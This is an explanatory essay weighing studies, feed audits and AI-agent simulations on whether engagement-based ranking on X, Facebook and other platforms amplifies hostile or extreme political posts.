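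In 2018, Facebook introduced a News Feed update called "Meaningful Social Interactions". *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) describes how the update gave more weight to comments, shares and reactions, and less to interactions with strangers, small pages and groups of non-friends. Facebook's reactions include an angry face as well as a heart, so a rule that rewards reactions in general can reward a post for making people furious. The update's emphasis on friends resembles X's change of July 2026, which is one reason to doubt that favouring friends is enough to keep a feed calm.

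D'Ignazi and colleagues think such changes can also spread the tastes of the most committed users to everyone else on their side. People with extreme views like and share more articles than moderates do. If the ranking favors articles with more likes and shares, the ones extreme users prefer move up, and moderates click on them partly because they are near the top.

The researchers first measured the habits this argument depends on. In May and June 2025, they showed 432 Americans randomly ordered lists of ten news articles about a single event, from outlets ranging from extreme left to extreme right. The lists covered gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. Participants clicked on one article per list, then said whether they would like it, share it, do both or do nothing.

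Each place higher in the list made people about 9% more likely to click an article, so they were a little over twice as likely to click the top article as the tenth. People preferred articles from their own part of the political spectrum. Those on the extreme left and extreme right would like or share about half of the articles they opened, compared with 30 to 40% for moderates and people in the centre.

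The team then let 1,534 people influence the rankings that later participants saw. In the neutral version, everyone shared one ranking, and each click added 1 point to an article's popularity. In the other version, a like or share added another 100 points, and left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers each had a separate ranking based only on their own group's choices. There, a click by someone on the extreme left was worth about 51 points on average, compared with 31 to 41 for a click by a moderate in the same group. The difference is modest, but it grows because an article that moves up the list gets more clicks from later participants.

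These were the average positions that resulted, with 1 at the top of the list:

| Outlet's leaning | Neutral ranking, all readers | Engagement rewarded, left-leaning readers | Engagement rewarded, right-leaning readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme left | 6.0 | 4.1 | 7.7 |
| Moderate left | 4.7 | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| Centre | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Moderate right | 6.7 | 7.6 | 4.0 |
| Extreme right | 7.7 | 8.7 | 3.2 |

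Clicks on extreme articles from the reader's own side rose by about 20%, and clicks on centrist articles fell by 15 to 20%. Centrist readers' choices hardly changed. The rise in extreme choices was not statistically significant for climate change, and the gap between left and right readers did not grow for gender policies. Each version had only three separate rankings per topic, too few to test significance by comparing whole rankings, but tests on single clicks and on blocks of 10 to 50 clicks gave the same pattern.

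The experiment changed two things at once, the reward for engagement and the separate rankings. To separate their effects, D'Ignazi and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of each setting, using the habits they had measured in the first experiment. Either change alone made reading more extreme and more divided, and the separate rankings had the larger effect. The simulations had predicted fairly well which topics and versions would produce the most extreme choices in the real experiment, with a correlation of 0.88.

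The results in the table, however, look much more like a bubble with more extreme members than an anti-bubble. Rewarding engagement moved extreme allies up and opponents down. Among the opponents who remained, moderate outlets still ranked above extreme ones for both left-leaning and right-leaning readers.

The design may explain that result. Participants could like or share an article but couldn't reply to it, and people mostly like and share things they agree with. The experiment rewarded likes but left out replies, which are the only reason the hostile opponent wins in the toy case. D'Ignazi and colleagues suggest that the mechanism could be stronger on real platforms, where people can also comment. That might be true of extremism in general, but comments could also change which extremists benefit, by letting readers promote the opponents they can't stand.

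### Do hostile posts really draw more reactions?

Studies disagree about whether hostile or extreme political material draws more engagement than moderate material, partly because "engagement" covers several different acts. A post could easily get fewer clicks and likes than another but more replies, so two studies could reach opposite conclusions about the same post. D'Ignazi and colleagues' neutral ranking counted only clicks, and centrist articles ranked highest by a wide margin, with an average position of 2.4 out of 10. This shows that people don't always choose the most extreme item on a list, but it doesn't directly test tone, because extreme outlets aren't necessarily hostile and a news headline isn't an insult from a stranger.

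Another problem is that total engagement doesn't show which readers reacted. Milli and colleagues cite observational studies in which tweets with more emotion or more hostility towards the other party tended to receive more engagement. But a tweet that insults conservatives may collect 10,000 likes, nearly all of them from liberals. Those likes don't tell us how likely a conservative is to react, and a personalised system ranks a conservative's feed by that person's own predicted reactions. To explain the anti-bubble, we need to know how often people reply to hostile posts from the other side compared with calm ones, which a count of all readers' reactions doesn't show.

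Milli and colleagues also object that much of this research ignores whom users choose to follow. Even without ranking, emotional posts might get more engagement because people follow emotional accounts. Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one only partly addresses this, since users might also prefer the angrier posts from accounts they already follow but have no way to ask for them. Similarly, studies of YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme political channels through their own subscriptions and links on other sites, although many people had believed that its recommendations were leading viewers there step by step.

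## The view that people, more than algorithms, pick the worst opponents

If viewers can find extreme YouTube channels without a recommendation, people can probably find hateful opponents without one. On this view, users would see a bad sample of the other side under almost any ranking rule. Hostile people write more than their share of political posts, and other users share the worst of those posts. Posters then notice which posts win approval, and the network that forms from these habits gives loud people the largest audiences.

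### Who does the posting

Political talk online seems nastier than political talk in person. A popular explanation is that ordinary people become more hostile online because human psychology is suited to face-to-face conversation. Bor and Petersen (2021) call this the mismatch hypothesis in *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility*. They tested it in eight studies with 8,434 participants, using cross-national surveys and behavioural experiments. They examined whether the internet makes people behave worse, attracts worse people and puts off nicer ones, or makes the same behaviour seem worse.

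Bor and Petersen found no good evidence that people change for the worse online, and only limited evidence that online discussion attracts a different crowd. The hostile participants were people who want status and are drawn to politics, and they were just as hostile offline. Bor and Petersen also offer initial evidence that online discussions feel worse partly because more people can see what hostile individuals do there. The man in the cycle lane dispute who thinks injured cyclists deserve it may say so in the pub too, where four people hear him, but the whole town can read what he posts online.

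This suggests that the hostility comes from somewhere other than the software, though the software may still be partly to blame because ranking helps decide which posts people can see. *The social media discourse of engaged partisans is toxic*, a 2023 study of Reddit, a site made up of separate discussion forums, supports this. It found that people who were especially toxic in partisan forums were also especially toxic in forums unrelated to politics. The researchers found no sign that partisan forums had taught them to behave that way.

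Calmer people often keep quiet. In *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) recruited 520 Americans into six private Reddit communities and asked them to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks. The groups averaged 87 members and got only five new issues a week, so ranking software had little content to hide. Even so, 189 participants never commented. Those who found the discussions toxic, disrespectful or unconstructive were the most likely to stay silent. Among participants who did comment, however, those who found the discussions toxic commented more.

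The same impression therefore seems to have discouraged some people from commenting and encouraged others. It wasn't necessarily fair, since comments were rarely toxic by the researchers' measure, and a group's measured toxicity correlated only weakly (0.15) with how toxic its members thought it was. Heavy commenters may also have come to see their group as toxic because they spent four weeks arguing in it. Paying people $2 for each day they commented spread participation more evenly, but reminders to stay civil didn't.

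Small differences in how often people post can make a hostile minority look larger than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of 1,000 objectors to the cycle lane are hostile and each write five posts a month, while half of the other 970 write one and the rest write none. The hostile 3% then write about 24% of the posts. A feed that showed every post in chronological order would make hostile objectors look about eight times as common as they are.

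A much larger comparison supports part of this account. In *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024) ran an automatic toxicity detector on about 500 million comments from eight platforms. The oldest comments came from Usenet, an early network of online discussion groups. The detector classified about 8% of comments in Usenet's political groups between 1992 and 2005 as toxic, compared with 7% in discussions of news on Twitter and 6% on Facebook. Usenet had no engagement-based ranking, so people evidently write toxic comments at roughly the modern rate without it.

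But Avalle and colleagues also found that most active users had written at least one toxic comment. Extremely toxic users made up between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, too few to account for all the toxicity. This fits poorly with the idea that a small group is responsible, although someone who has written hundreds of comments counts toward the majority even if only one was toxic. The platform seems to matter as well, since 19% of political comments were toxic on Voat, an unmoderated site. The study measured what people wrote but not how much of it others saw, so a feed could still show everyone a rare kind of comment first.

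Differences between countries give another reason to look beyond software. Bor, Marie and colleagues surveyed 15,202 people in 30 countries for *Social media users experience more political hostility* (2026). Dolan reported in *Social media users tend to face more political hostility* (2026) that users in less democratic and less economically equal countries encountered considerably more hostility online. The big platforms operate across much of the world, so a design they use everywhere can't by itself explain why users in some countries encounter more hostility, though it might magnify the differences.

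### Who passes it on

Users often see an opponent's hostile post because an ally has quoted it to mock it. American political bloggers call one version of this "nutpicking", a word the blogger Kevin Drum popularised in 2006. It means searching the comments on an opponent's website for the craziest one and treating it as typical. Nutpicking is a way of finding weak men, and it works better when there are more comments to search.

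The more posts people can choose from, the nastier the worst one is likely to be. If the nastiness of opponents' posts follows a bell curve, the worst of 100 posts will, on average, be about 2.5 standard deviations nastier than a typical one, the worst of 10,000 about 3.9, and the worst of a million about 4.9. In 1985, someone who wanted to embarrass their opponents had the letters page of the local paper to work with. Someone today can search a whole platform and will find something much worse, even if opponents are exactly as polite as they were then. They don't need to search, because thousands of like-minded people are also reading and will pass along whatever appals them most.

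People also pick out the worst opponents in media that have no ranking software. Free Beacon's *How Not to Escape Your 'Filter Bubble'*, written after Donald Trump's election in 2016, criticises Right Richter, a newsletter about right-wing media for people who don't usually read them. It complains that the newsletter focused on figures such as the provocateur Milo Yiannopoulos and the Proud Boys, a far-right group, and mentioned mainstream conservatives mainly when they had embarrassed themselves. The article's author is hardly neutral, admitting that the newsletter's editor had recently quarrelled with one of the author's colleagues. The author also chose Right Richter from several similar guides because it best illustrates the point, which is much the same reason people choose weak men, the real opponents who are easiest to criticise.

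Scott Alexander's 2014 essay "The Toxoplasma of Rage", published on his blog Slate Star Codex, tries to explain why bad examples spread so widely. It opens by comparing two groups that campaign for animals. PETA offered to pay the water bills of poor families in Detroit if they gave up meat, and people argued about the offer all over the internet. Vegan Outreach works more quietly for the same cause, and few people have heard of it. Hardly anyone objects to its work, so people have little reason to bring it up.

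Alexander thinks activists have a reason to rally around doubtful cases, even though their clearest case should persuade the most people. Everyone condemns an obvious injustice, so condemning it doesn't show which side someone is on. Defending a doubtful case shows real commitment. Opponents gladly spread the same cases as proof of the activists' bad judgement. Each side's posts provoke the other's, and Alexander compares the result to toxoplasma, a parasite that passes back and forth between cats and rodents.

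In the cycle lane dispute, the lane's supporters can easily jeer at the man who thinks injured cyclists have it coming, but not at the pharmacist's delivery count. The man also draws in other objectors. As Alexander explains in the earlier essay on weak men, an attack on the worst member of a group threatens the reputation of everyone in it, so decent members feel they have to respond. Some of them will say he didn't mean it literally, and the lane's supporters will share screenshots of those defences as well.

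Alexander didn't measure anything and chose the examples after seeing which stories had spread. Some famous cases don't fit the argument. The 2020 video of a Minneapolis police officer killing George Floyd spread worldwide, although politicians of both parties condemned what it showed. Disagreement evidently isn't necessary for a story to spread, but it may still help when the story itself is less shocking.

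Better evidence comes from a 2021 study by Steve Rathje and colleagues, which analysed nearly 3 million Facebook and Twitter posts by news outlets and members of Congress. People shared posts about the opposing side about twice as often as posts about their own, according to *Hostility towards outsiders motivates engagement on social media* (Hedrih, 2025). Opponents didn't write these posts, so a liberal who learns about conservatives this way sees what other liberals chose to say about them.

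Such findings deserve some suspicion, however. According to a well-known earlier result, called "moral contagion", tweets spread further the more moral and emotional words they contain. Jason Burton and colleagues re-examined it in 2021 and found that a model based on those words did no better than a meaningless one based on how often a tweet contained the letters X, Y and Z. In a large, noisy dataset, almost anything can appear to predict sharing. Burton and colleagues did not test words about the out-group, and a doubling is harder to dismiss than a small effect. But people mention their opponents more during elections and scandals, when they may also share more of everything. Facebook and Twitter were also ranking posts at the time, so their algorithms contributed to the share counts.

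The caption an ally adds to a screenshot may matter as well. "This is what they want" is a natural caption for a screenshot of one of the other side's worst members. Dolan (2026), in *The grammar of political hate*, reports research linking broad claims on Facebook about what "Democrats want" to more partisan prejudice in the replies. That is a correlation, and pages that write this way probably attract prejudiced readers anyway.

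### What posters learn from applause

People can see how many likes and shares their posts get, and they may adjust what they post in response. A 2021 study by William Brady and colleagues, covering 7,331 Twitter users and 12.7 million tweets, found that users whose outrage earned more likes and shares were more likely to express outrage later. Two experiments with 240 people gave similar results, which makes it less likely that angry events drove both the outrage and the likes and shares. People also copied the level of outrage around them. In ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was already normal, feedback had less effect.

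The Reddit experiment by Oswald and colleagues gives weaker support for this view. Participants commented more after their earlier comments had won upvotes, but this is only a correlation, and calm commenters may respond to upvotes as much as hostile ones do.

Politicians have more reason than most people to study their audience. *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (Frimer, Aujla and colleagues, 2022) examined all 1.3 million tweets that members of Congress posted since 2009. Incivility rose by 23% over a decade, and members became less civil after their uncivil tweets received more likes and retweets.

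Kistner, Heseltine and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Partisanship and Representation in Online Congressional Communications*, added Facebook posts and email newsletters, covering 2009 to 2022. The study has since appeared in the *American Political Science Review*, as Petrova reported in *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds* (2026). Researchers read about 43,000 messages and used them to train software to classify millions more. One category was attacks on the opposing party's politicians or policies. The 2025 working paper compares the response to such attacks with the response to the same member's average post in the same Congress, so a few famous members can't produce the difference:

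| | Likes | Shares or retweets | Comments or replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on Twitter | +60% | +80% | +79% |
| Attacks on Facebook | +21% | +86% | +93% |

Posts about helping constituents, getting things done or working with the other party drew less engagement than average. Yet in surveys and experiments, people approve more of a representative who describes accomplishments than of one who attacks the other party. Kistner and colleagues, who cite this research, call the mismatch a "social media feedback mirage". Representatives who treat likes as a measure of voters' opinion would misjudge what voters want.

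It is less clear whether members really learn to attack from likes and retweets. Attacks did grow, from 5–10% of messages in the early years to 15–20% by the end of 2022. But rhetoric also became more partisan and negative in newsletters, which readers can't like or retweet. On a two-point scale of partisan language, the gap between the parties grew from 0.46 to 0.77 on Twitter and from 0.55 to 0.82 in newsletters. Ranking can't easily explain the change in newsletters, since no feed ranks them. The idea that politicians learned from likes to be nasty can't easily explain it either, unless their staff carried habits from one medium to the other. Politics itself may have become harsher. Attacks rose sharply after Trump won in 2016, and Democrats accounted for most of that rise.

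The same data show that posts became a poorer guide to how some politicians voted. Between 2011 and 2022, the average Republican member's language became about 2.1 SD more partisan, while the comparable shift in voting was about 0.2 SD. Democrats' language showed no significant trend on this measure, but on a second measure, their trend was about half as large as the Republicans'.

*Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates’ Issue Agendas on Twitter* (Ramaswamy and Bailey, 2026) analysed over 3.4 million tweets by congressional candidates in 2020 and 2022. Tweets about guns, abortion or Trump's impeachment drew far more engagement than tweets about the economy or health care. Even so, candidates mostly discussed the issues voters cared about, and those who gained the most engagement from divisive subjects were no more likely to raise them. This seems to be partly because the extra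 engagement shrinks as a candidate returns to a divisive subject.

This finding doesn't contradict Frimer and colleagues, who studied tone. A candidate can tweet about hospital bills every day and still get ruder about who is to blame for them. But the finding shows that rewarding a kind of post doesn't guarantee people will write more of it.

Reporters can also encourage hostility, with no algorithm involved. PsyPost's *Republican lawmakers lead the trend of using insults to chase media attention* reports an analysis of 2.2 million public statements by members of Congress, including floor speeches and press releases. Personal insults brought politicians more media attention, but not better results in elections or lawmaking.

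This part of the case for blaming people is compatible with blaming software too. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that engagement ranking is a "selection environment". It rewards some messages, posters learn which ones spread, and the supply of messages available to everyone gradually changes. An insult that ranking shows to 50,000 people will earn more likes than one that only the author's 300 followers see, so if people learn from likes, ranking affects what they learn.

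Clementson's article is a commentary and doesn't estimate the size of this effect, which would be hard to measure. If an experiment gives a few thousand users a chronological feed, posters' audiences stay almost the same, so posters have no reason to change what they post. Such an experiment could show no effect on users' opinions even if ranking had made the whole platform angrier over ten years.

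### A simulated network without a ranking algorithm

*Can We Fix Social Media* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) used simulated people to approximate social media without ranking. The simulation had 500 users, each with an age, income, religion, party and other traits taken from a survey of American voters. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, filled out their biographies and decided what they did. At each of 10,000 steps, one user saw ten posts, five from accounts they followed and five from strangers, and could write a post about a news headline, repost something or follow someone.

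The users sorted themselves by party. Larooij and Törnberg measured this on a scale from −1, where people follow only their own side, to 1, where they follow only the other side. The average over five runs was −0.84, meaning about 92% of the links joined people on the same side. A tenth of the posts got 90% of the reposts, and more partisan users had slightly more followers and reposts.

Larooij and Törnberg describe this basic version as having no recommendation algorithm, but half the feed consisted of strangers' posts that many users had reposted, which is a simple kind of engagement-based ranking. A second version, which showed strangers' posts newest first, is a better test. Attention became much more equal, and the most popular user averaged 56 followers instead of 203. But users followed their own side as much as before, and the link between extremity and popularity grew stronger.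 Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when the rest of the feed is unremarkable.

This is the most direct evidence for the claim that selection would happen under any ranking rule, but it is weak. In the basic version, the correlation between partisanship and number of followers was 0.11, so partisanship accounted for only about 1% of the variation in follower counts, and in one of the five runs the correlation was almost zero. The simulation measured how partisan popular users were, but not whether they were hostile or whether the other side saw them. A network where 92% of links stay within a party looks more like a bubble than an anti-bubble. The simulated users couldn't reply to posts or quote them with a comment, so they had no way to mock an opponent for their friends' entertainment.

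Another problem is that language models learn from text people have written, including a great deal about how partisans behave online. When a model plays a conservative choosing whom to follow, it may be reproducing a familiar story about social media. Larooij and Törnberg got the same broad patterns from two other models, but those were probably trained on much of the same text. They warn about built-in bias and call their findings a starting point.

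Simulations of this kind sometimes match human behaviour. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), a team that includes a researcher at Meta built 13,835 simulated users and tested ways to get them to engage with verified news. Adding news to the feed had an effect in the same direction as in a comparable study with people. This result gives some support for using simulations to study engagement with news, but it is little evidence about which users become popular over thousands of steps, where a small bias in the model could accumulate. In the same simulation, moving news to a prominent place in the feed had a larger effect than adding more of it, so simulated users also respond to ranking.

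### Ranking can reward what people already do

The view that people pick the worst opponents and the view that algorithms do can both be true. Software that predicts reactions can only learn from the reactions people have, and the loop in which angry replies bring more angry posts starts when somebody replies. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling* (2026) describes a test on Bluesky, a platform similar to X, around the 2024 US election, in which an engagement-based feed amplified moral and emotional posts and posts about the user's own group. People wrote those posts and reacted to them, and the ranking made them more prominent.

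As in the toy case, the weights matter. By the Congress study's figures, politicians' attacks would have a modest advantage if Facebook ranked only by likes, but ranking only by comments would nearly double their score.

The effects multiply, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for what share. Of the 1,000 objectors in the earlier example, 3% are hostile. They post ten times as often as the others on average, so they write 24% of the posts. If users also pass on hostile posts twice as readily as calm ones, the hostile share of what circulates rises to about 38%. If the ranking is also 3.4 times as likely to show a hostile post as a calm one, the ratio that a lead of half a standard deviation gave earlier, the hostile share of what users see rises to about 68%.

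| What is at work | Hostile share of objectors' posts on the screen |
|---|---|
| Nothing (everyone posts equally, no selection) | 3% |
| Ranking only | 10% |
| Posting and sharing habits only | 38% |
| Habits and ranking together | 68% |

With these invented numbers, people do more of the selecting than the software does. A chronological feed would still show far too many hostile objectors, as the people-first view predicts. But ranking adds 30 percentage points on top of people's habits and only 7 without them. The ranking rule therefore matters more as people behave worse, at least until hostile posts have almost filled the feed.

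The table is also based on the assumption that habits are fixed. If Clementson is right that ranking teaches people what to post, some of the 38% is also due to the software. A platform could change its ranking rule in an afternoon, but that part would shrink only slowly. The man who thinks injured cyclists deserve it would keep posting the same thing, perhaps for months, before he noticed that fewer people were answering.

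## What audits find in real feeds

Audits count the kinds of posts that appear in real feeds. An auditor collects the posts that a ranked feed and a chronological feed would each show the same person at the same moment. People or software then label each post for things like tone and political side, and the auditor compares the two sets.

If the anti-bubble complaint is right, ranking adds hostile posts from the reader's opponents. But ranking could also add posts from the reader's allies that insult the other side, and a count of hostile posts wouldn't show the difference.

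### Getting hold of a feed

Platforms rarely let outsiders see what users see, so some auditors recruit users to install a browser extension that copies their feeds. These users have real friends and real emotional reactions, but they are expensive to recruit, and nobody can rerun a person's year on X with different habits to see how their feed would change.

Other auditors create fake accounts, known as sock puppets. The auditors control exactly what each account does, but most accounts follow a simple script that gives the platform very little information for inferring their politics. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) describes 25 sock puppets that watched partisan videos. An account counted as trained only if more than 35% of the videos TikTok then recommended were political and more of those came from the intended side than from the other.

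Neither method fully isolates the effect of ranking. A ranked feed can include strangers' posts, so a difference between the feeds may come from the wider pool of posts rather than their order. The chronological feed also shows more from accounts that post often. In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, the news agency Reuters appeared 532 times in users' chronological feeds and only 14 times in their ranked ones. News agencies rarely post insults, so a ranked feed with fewer of their headlines will be angrier on average, even if the posts that replace them are no angrier than the rest of the feed.

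### Twitter in February 2023

For that audit, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension copied the first ten posts of each user's ranked feed, covering the page so the user couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten newest posts from the user's chronological feed and shuffled the two sets together. For each post, users said whether the author seemed angry, whether the post was political and, if so, which way it leaned, and whether it expressed hostility towards the other side. They also said how it made them feel about the left and the right, and whether they wanted to see posts like it. Many users took part more than once, which produced 1,730 pairs of feeds. On average, only 2.35 of the ten posts appeared in both.

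The two feeds contained similar amounts of politics, but the political posts were different:

| Share of political posts that… | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Effect of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| have an author who seems angry | 52% | 62% | anger +0.75 SD |
| express hostility towards the other side | 37% | 44% | hostility +0.24 SD |
| seem far left or far right | 12% | 18% | partisanship +0.24 SD |
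| make the user feel worse about opponents | 34% | 38% | feelings −0.17 SD |
| the user doesn't want to see | 16% | 22% | wanting such posts −0.18 SD |

To calculate the effects, the researchers averaged each user's answers within each feed, then divided the average difference between the feeds by the standard deviation (SD) of the chronological averages. For hostility, they counted non-political posts as zero, so 8.5% of all chronological posts were hostile, compared with 11.6% of all ranked posts. Dividing the gap of 0.031 by the SD of about 0.13 gives an effect of about 0.24 SD.

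The increase in hostile posts is small by conventional standards, at one extra in every 32 posts. Milli and colleagues cite another audit, by Paul Bouchaud and colleagues, in which users viewed about 30 posts per session. At that rate, a typical user would see roughly one more hostile post per visit. The effect on anger in political posts is much larger.

Users' politics may have biased their judgements, so the researchers also had GPT-4, an AI model, label the posts. With its labels, the effect was nearly the same for hostility, at 0.25 standard deviations, and larger for anger.

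Ranking also made users feel slightly better about their own side (0.08 SD). Overall, users wanted posts like the ranked ones slightly more than posts like the chronological ones (0.06 SD), but for political posts they preferred the chronological feed. They still wanted 56% of the political posts in their ranked feeds, compared with 60% in their chronological ones, and the posts they wanted therefore included some of the hostile ones.

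### Most hostile posts came from allies

Milli and colleagues counted a post as hostile if someone on the left attacked the right, or the reverse, regardless of which side the reader was on. A Democrat's feed could therefore count as more hostile because Republicans were insulting Democrats or Democrats were insulting Republicans.

The study's supplement splits the political posts by the reader's side, which makes it possible to limit how much of the hostility came from opponents. In left-leaning users' ranked feeds, 43% of political posts were hostile, but only 16% came from the right at all. Even if every post from the right was hostile, the left must have written the other 27%. Allies therefore wrote at least 63% of the hostile posts. The same calculation works for the other feeds:

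| | Left-leaning users, chronological | Left-leaning users, ranked | Right-leaning users, chronological | Right-leaning users, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political posts that are hostile | 34% | 43% | 45% | 48% |
| Political posts by opponents | 8% | 16% | 21% | 21% |
| Opponents' posts that seem "far" left or right | 27% | 39% | 19% | 39% |
| Hostile posts written by allies (minimum) | 76% | 63% | 52% | 56% |

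In every feed, at least half of the hostile posts came from the user's own side and were aimed at opponents.

Besides adding hostile allies, ranking doubled opponents' share of political posts for left-leaning users, whereas a filter bubble would have reduced it. Some of those extra opponents were probably hostile, but the totals don't show how many.

Milli and colleagues also re-sorted each user's roughly twenty posts by what the user had said they wanted to see. The new feed contained less hostility towards the user's own side than the ranked feed, but about the same amount towards their opponents. The ranked feeds must have contained both kinds, and users mostly objected to hostility towards their own side.

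The clearest sign of an anti-bubble is in right-leaning users' feeds. Ranking replaced some ordinary opponents with extreme ones but left the total unchanged, so a study that only counted opponents would have missed the effect. Posts that users called "left" fell from 17% of political posts to 13%, while those they called "far left" rose from 4% to 8%. For left-leaning users, posts from the ordinary right and the far right both became more common, but the far right grew faster. Users on both sides rated 39% of the opponents' posts in their ranked feeds as far left or far right.

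Users chose these labels themselves, and someone may call a post far left because it made them angry. Only 188 of the users leaned right. When a post quoted another, users rated both, so the counts include some opponents who appeared because someone had quoted them, perhaps to mock them.

One account may also have distorted the results for left-leaning users. Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, appeared 1,387 times in ranked feeds and 151 times in chronological ones. No other account gained more than 144 appearances. During the study, the news outlet Platformer reported that Twitter had added code to boost Musk's posts, which Musk denied. By a rough calculation, if left-leaning users judged about 3 in 10 of the extra Musk posts to be right-leaning politics, his account alone would explain the whole doubling in opponents' share.

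### Posts that express other values

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of strangers' posts by examining which posts X's ranking favoured among those from accounts that users already followed. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American X users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, and surveyed them about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and the security of society. A language model then labelled the values that each post expressed.

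The researchers compared lists of values using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order, −1 if one reverses the other and 0 if they are unrelated. Users' own values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that ranking amplified. People tended to follow accounts that shared their values, and ranking then tended to favour those accounts' less typical posts. X amplified posts about security, tradition and obeying rules, and demoted posts about caring and dependability.

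A correlation of −0.15 is weak, so the feed leans slightly against users' values rather than reversing them. Most users evidently hadn't noticed, since both Democrats and Republicans thought the algorithm favoured values slightly like their own.

The mismatch was bigger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). When the researchers repeated the study, Democrats again had a mismatch (about −0.20), but Republicans had a very slight match (0.04).

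Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats argue with posts that offend their values, and that the algorithm takes the arguments as a request for more. They recorded what users did for a day after installing the extension, and compared the values in the posts with those of the users who reacted:

| Reaction | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
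| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

The pattern fits their explanation, since replies were the only reaction that didn't clearly follow users' values. But these data contain only 961 reactions by 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, as in the study's overall engagement figures, the argument is based on about 65 replies. The researchers say the mechanism still needs to be tested with an experiment and more data. Bier's later admission about the reply predictor makes the mechanism more plausible but doesn't explain the difference between the parties.

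Stanford HAI overstates this part of the study when it reports that users engage more with content they disagree with. Likes and reposts made up about 93% of reactions, and both went mainly to posts that matched users' values.

A simpler explanation for the party difference is also possible. The paper describes one amplification figure for each value. If those figures are the same for all users, a feed that favours tradition and security will suit most Republicans better than most Democrats, whether or not anyone replies to posts. Epstein told 404 Media that X may have more right-wing content, or that Democrats may be more inclined to engage with posts they disagree with, but declined to choose between the two.

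The researchers also did not measure hostility. 404 Media reported that X shows more ragebait to Democrats, but the values in a post don't determine its tone. A post defending tradition can be polite, and a post about caring for refugees can be full of abuse for people who want fewer of them. The study also left out hostile strangers, because the posts came from accounts the user had chosen to follow. It therefore supports the idea that ranking moves feeds away from what users value, but provides little evidence about which side the unwelcome posts come from.

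### Accounts that never reply

If a feed fills with hostile posts because its user sends angry replies, an account that never replies should get a calmer feed. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 such accounts on X from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November for *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*.

The AI model GPT-4o controlled the accounts, playing 14 characters with 80 accounts each. One character is a Black woman under 30 from Tennessee with a bachelor's degree, whose politics match the Pew Research Center's "Outsider Left" group. Each account chose whom to follow from X's suggestions, then browsed the ranked and chronological feeds four times a day each. For each post, the model decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Together, the accounts saw more than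 200,000 posts.

Toxic posts were 39.2% more common in the ranked feed, and polarising posts were 32.3% more common. The researchers used standard software to detect toxic language. They defined a polarising post as one that sets groups against each other, for instance by blaming one group or presenting it as a threat. They used a language model to identify these posts, after checking their system against 200 posts labelled by hand.

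These increases sound much larger than the effects Milli and colleagues found, partly because they are percentages of small starting shares. Toxic posts made up 3.9% of the chronological feed and about 5.4% of the ranked one, while polarising posts made up 14.0% and about 18.5%. Those differences amount to about 1.5 and 4.5 extra posts in every hundred, compared with about three extra hostile posts in every hundred in the 2023 audit.

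The average also hides a big difference between left-leaning and right-leaning accounts:

| Change from chronological to ranked feed | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning posts | −1% (not significant) | −17% |
| Right-leaning posts | +22% | +25% |
| Toxic posts | +80% | −4% (not significant) |
| Polarising posts | +37% | +26% |

Ranking added opponents and toxicity to the left-leaning accounts' feeds but didn't add allies, which largely fits the complaint that feeds show people hostile opponents rather than a bubble of allies. In the right-leaning accounts' feeds, it added allies and removed opponents, which looks more like a bubble.

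However, the researchers' main results don't show who wrote the toxic posts. Left-leaning accounts may have seen more abuse from the right, or more abuse of the right from their own side in the weeks after it lost an election. The 2023 figures are a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

There are also fewer independent cases than 1,120 accounts would suggest, because all 80 accounts for a character shared the same personality. The comparison between left and right therefore depends on eight left-leaning characters and six right-leaning ones. The confidence interval for the increase in toxic posts in left-leaning feeds runs from 50% to 110%, so an increase is very likely, but its size is uncertain.

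Morosini and colleagues compared complete feeds, including strangers' posts that could only appear in the ranked one. Their results therefore show the effect of switching feeds, not the effect of ranking on a fixed set of posts. That is what a user needs to know when choosing which tab to open, but an engineer deciding what to change would also need to know how much of the difference came from the ranking formula and how much from the search for strangers' posts.

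### What the silent accounts imply about the reply loop

None of these accounts posted an angry reply, yet the left-leaning ones got far more toxic posts in their ranked feeds. The effect therefore doesn't require a loop in which a user's angry replies bring more provocation.

X's model learns from everyone's behaviour, so it can predict from similar people's replies that a new account will reply to an insult. If that explanation is right, even a user who never argues would get a feed shaped by other people's arguments. Arguing may still make the feed worse, but an audit that uses silent accounts can't measure by how much.

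Opening the replies to a post could also have sent X a weaker signal of the same kind, because it shows interest in the argument beneath the post. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o to take some action at least once every five posts. If it tended to open the replies when its left-leaning characters saw an infuriating post, X could have learned from those clicks. Real people may behave differently, since many scroll past dozens of posts without touching anything.

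A better test would give matched accounts the same character and let only some of them reply. Morosini and colleagues suggest letting their agents write posts and replies in future, but note that this would need much closer ethical oversight because the agents would be arguing with real people.

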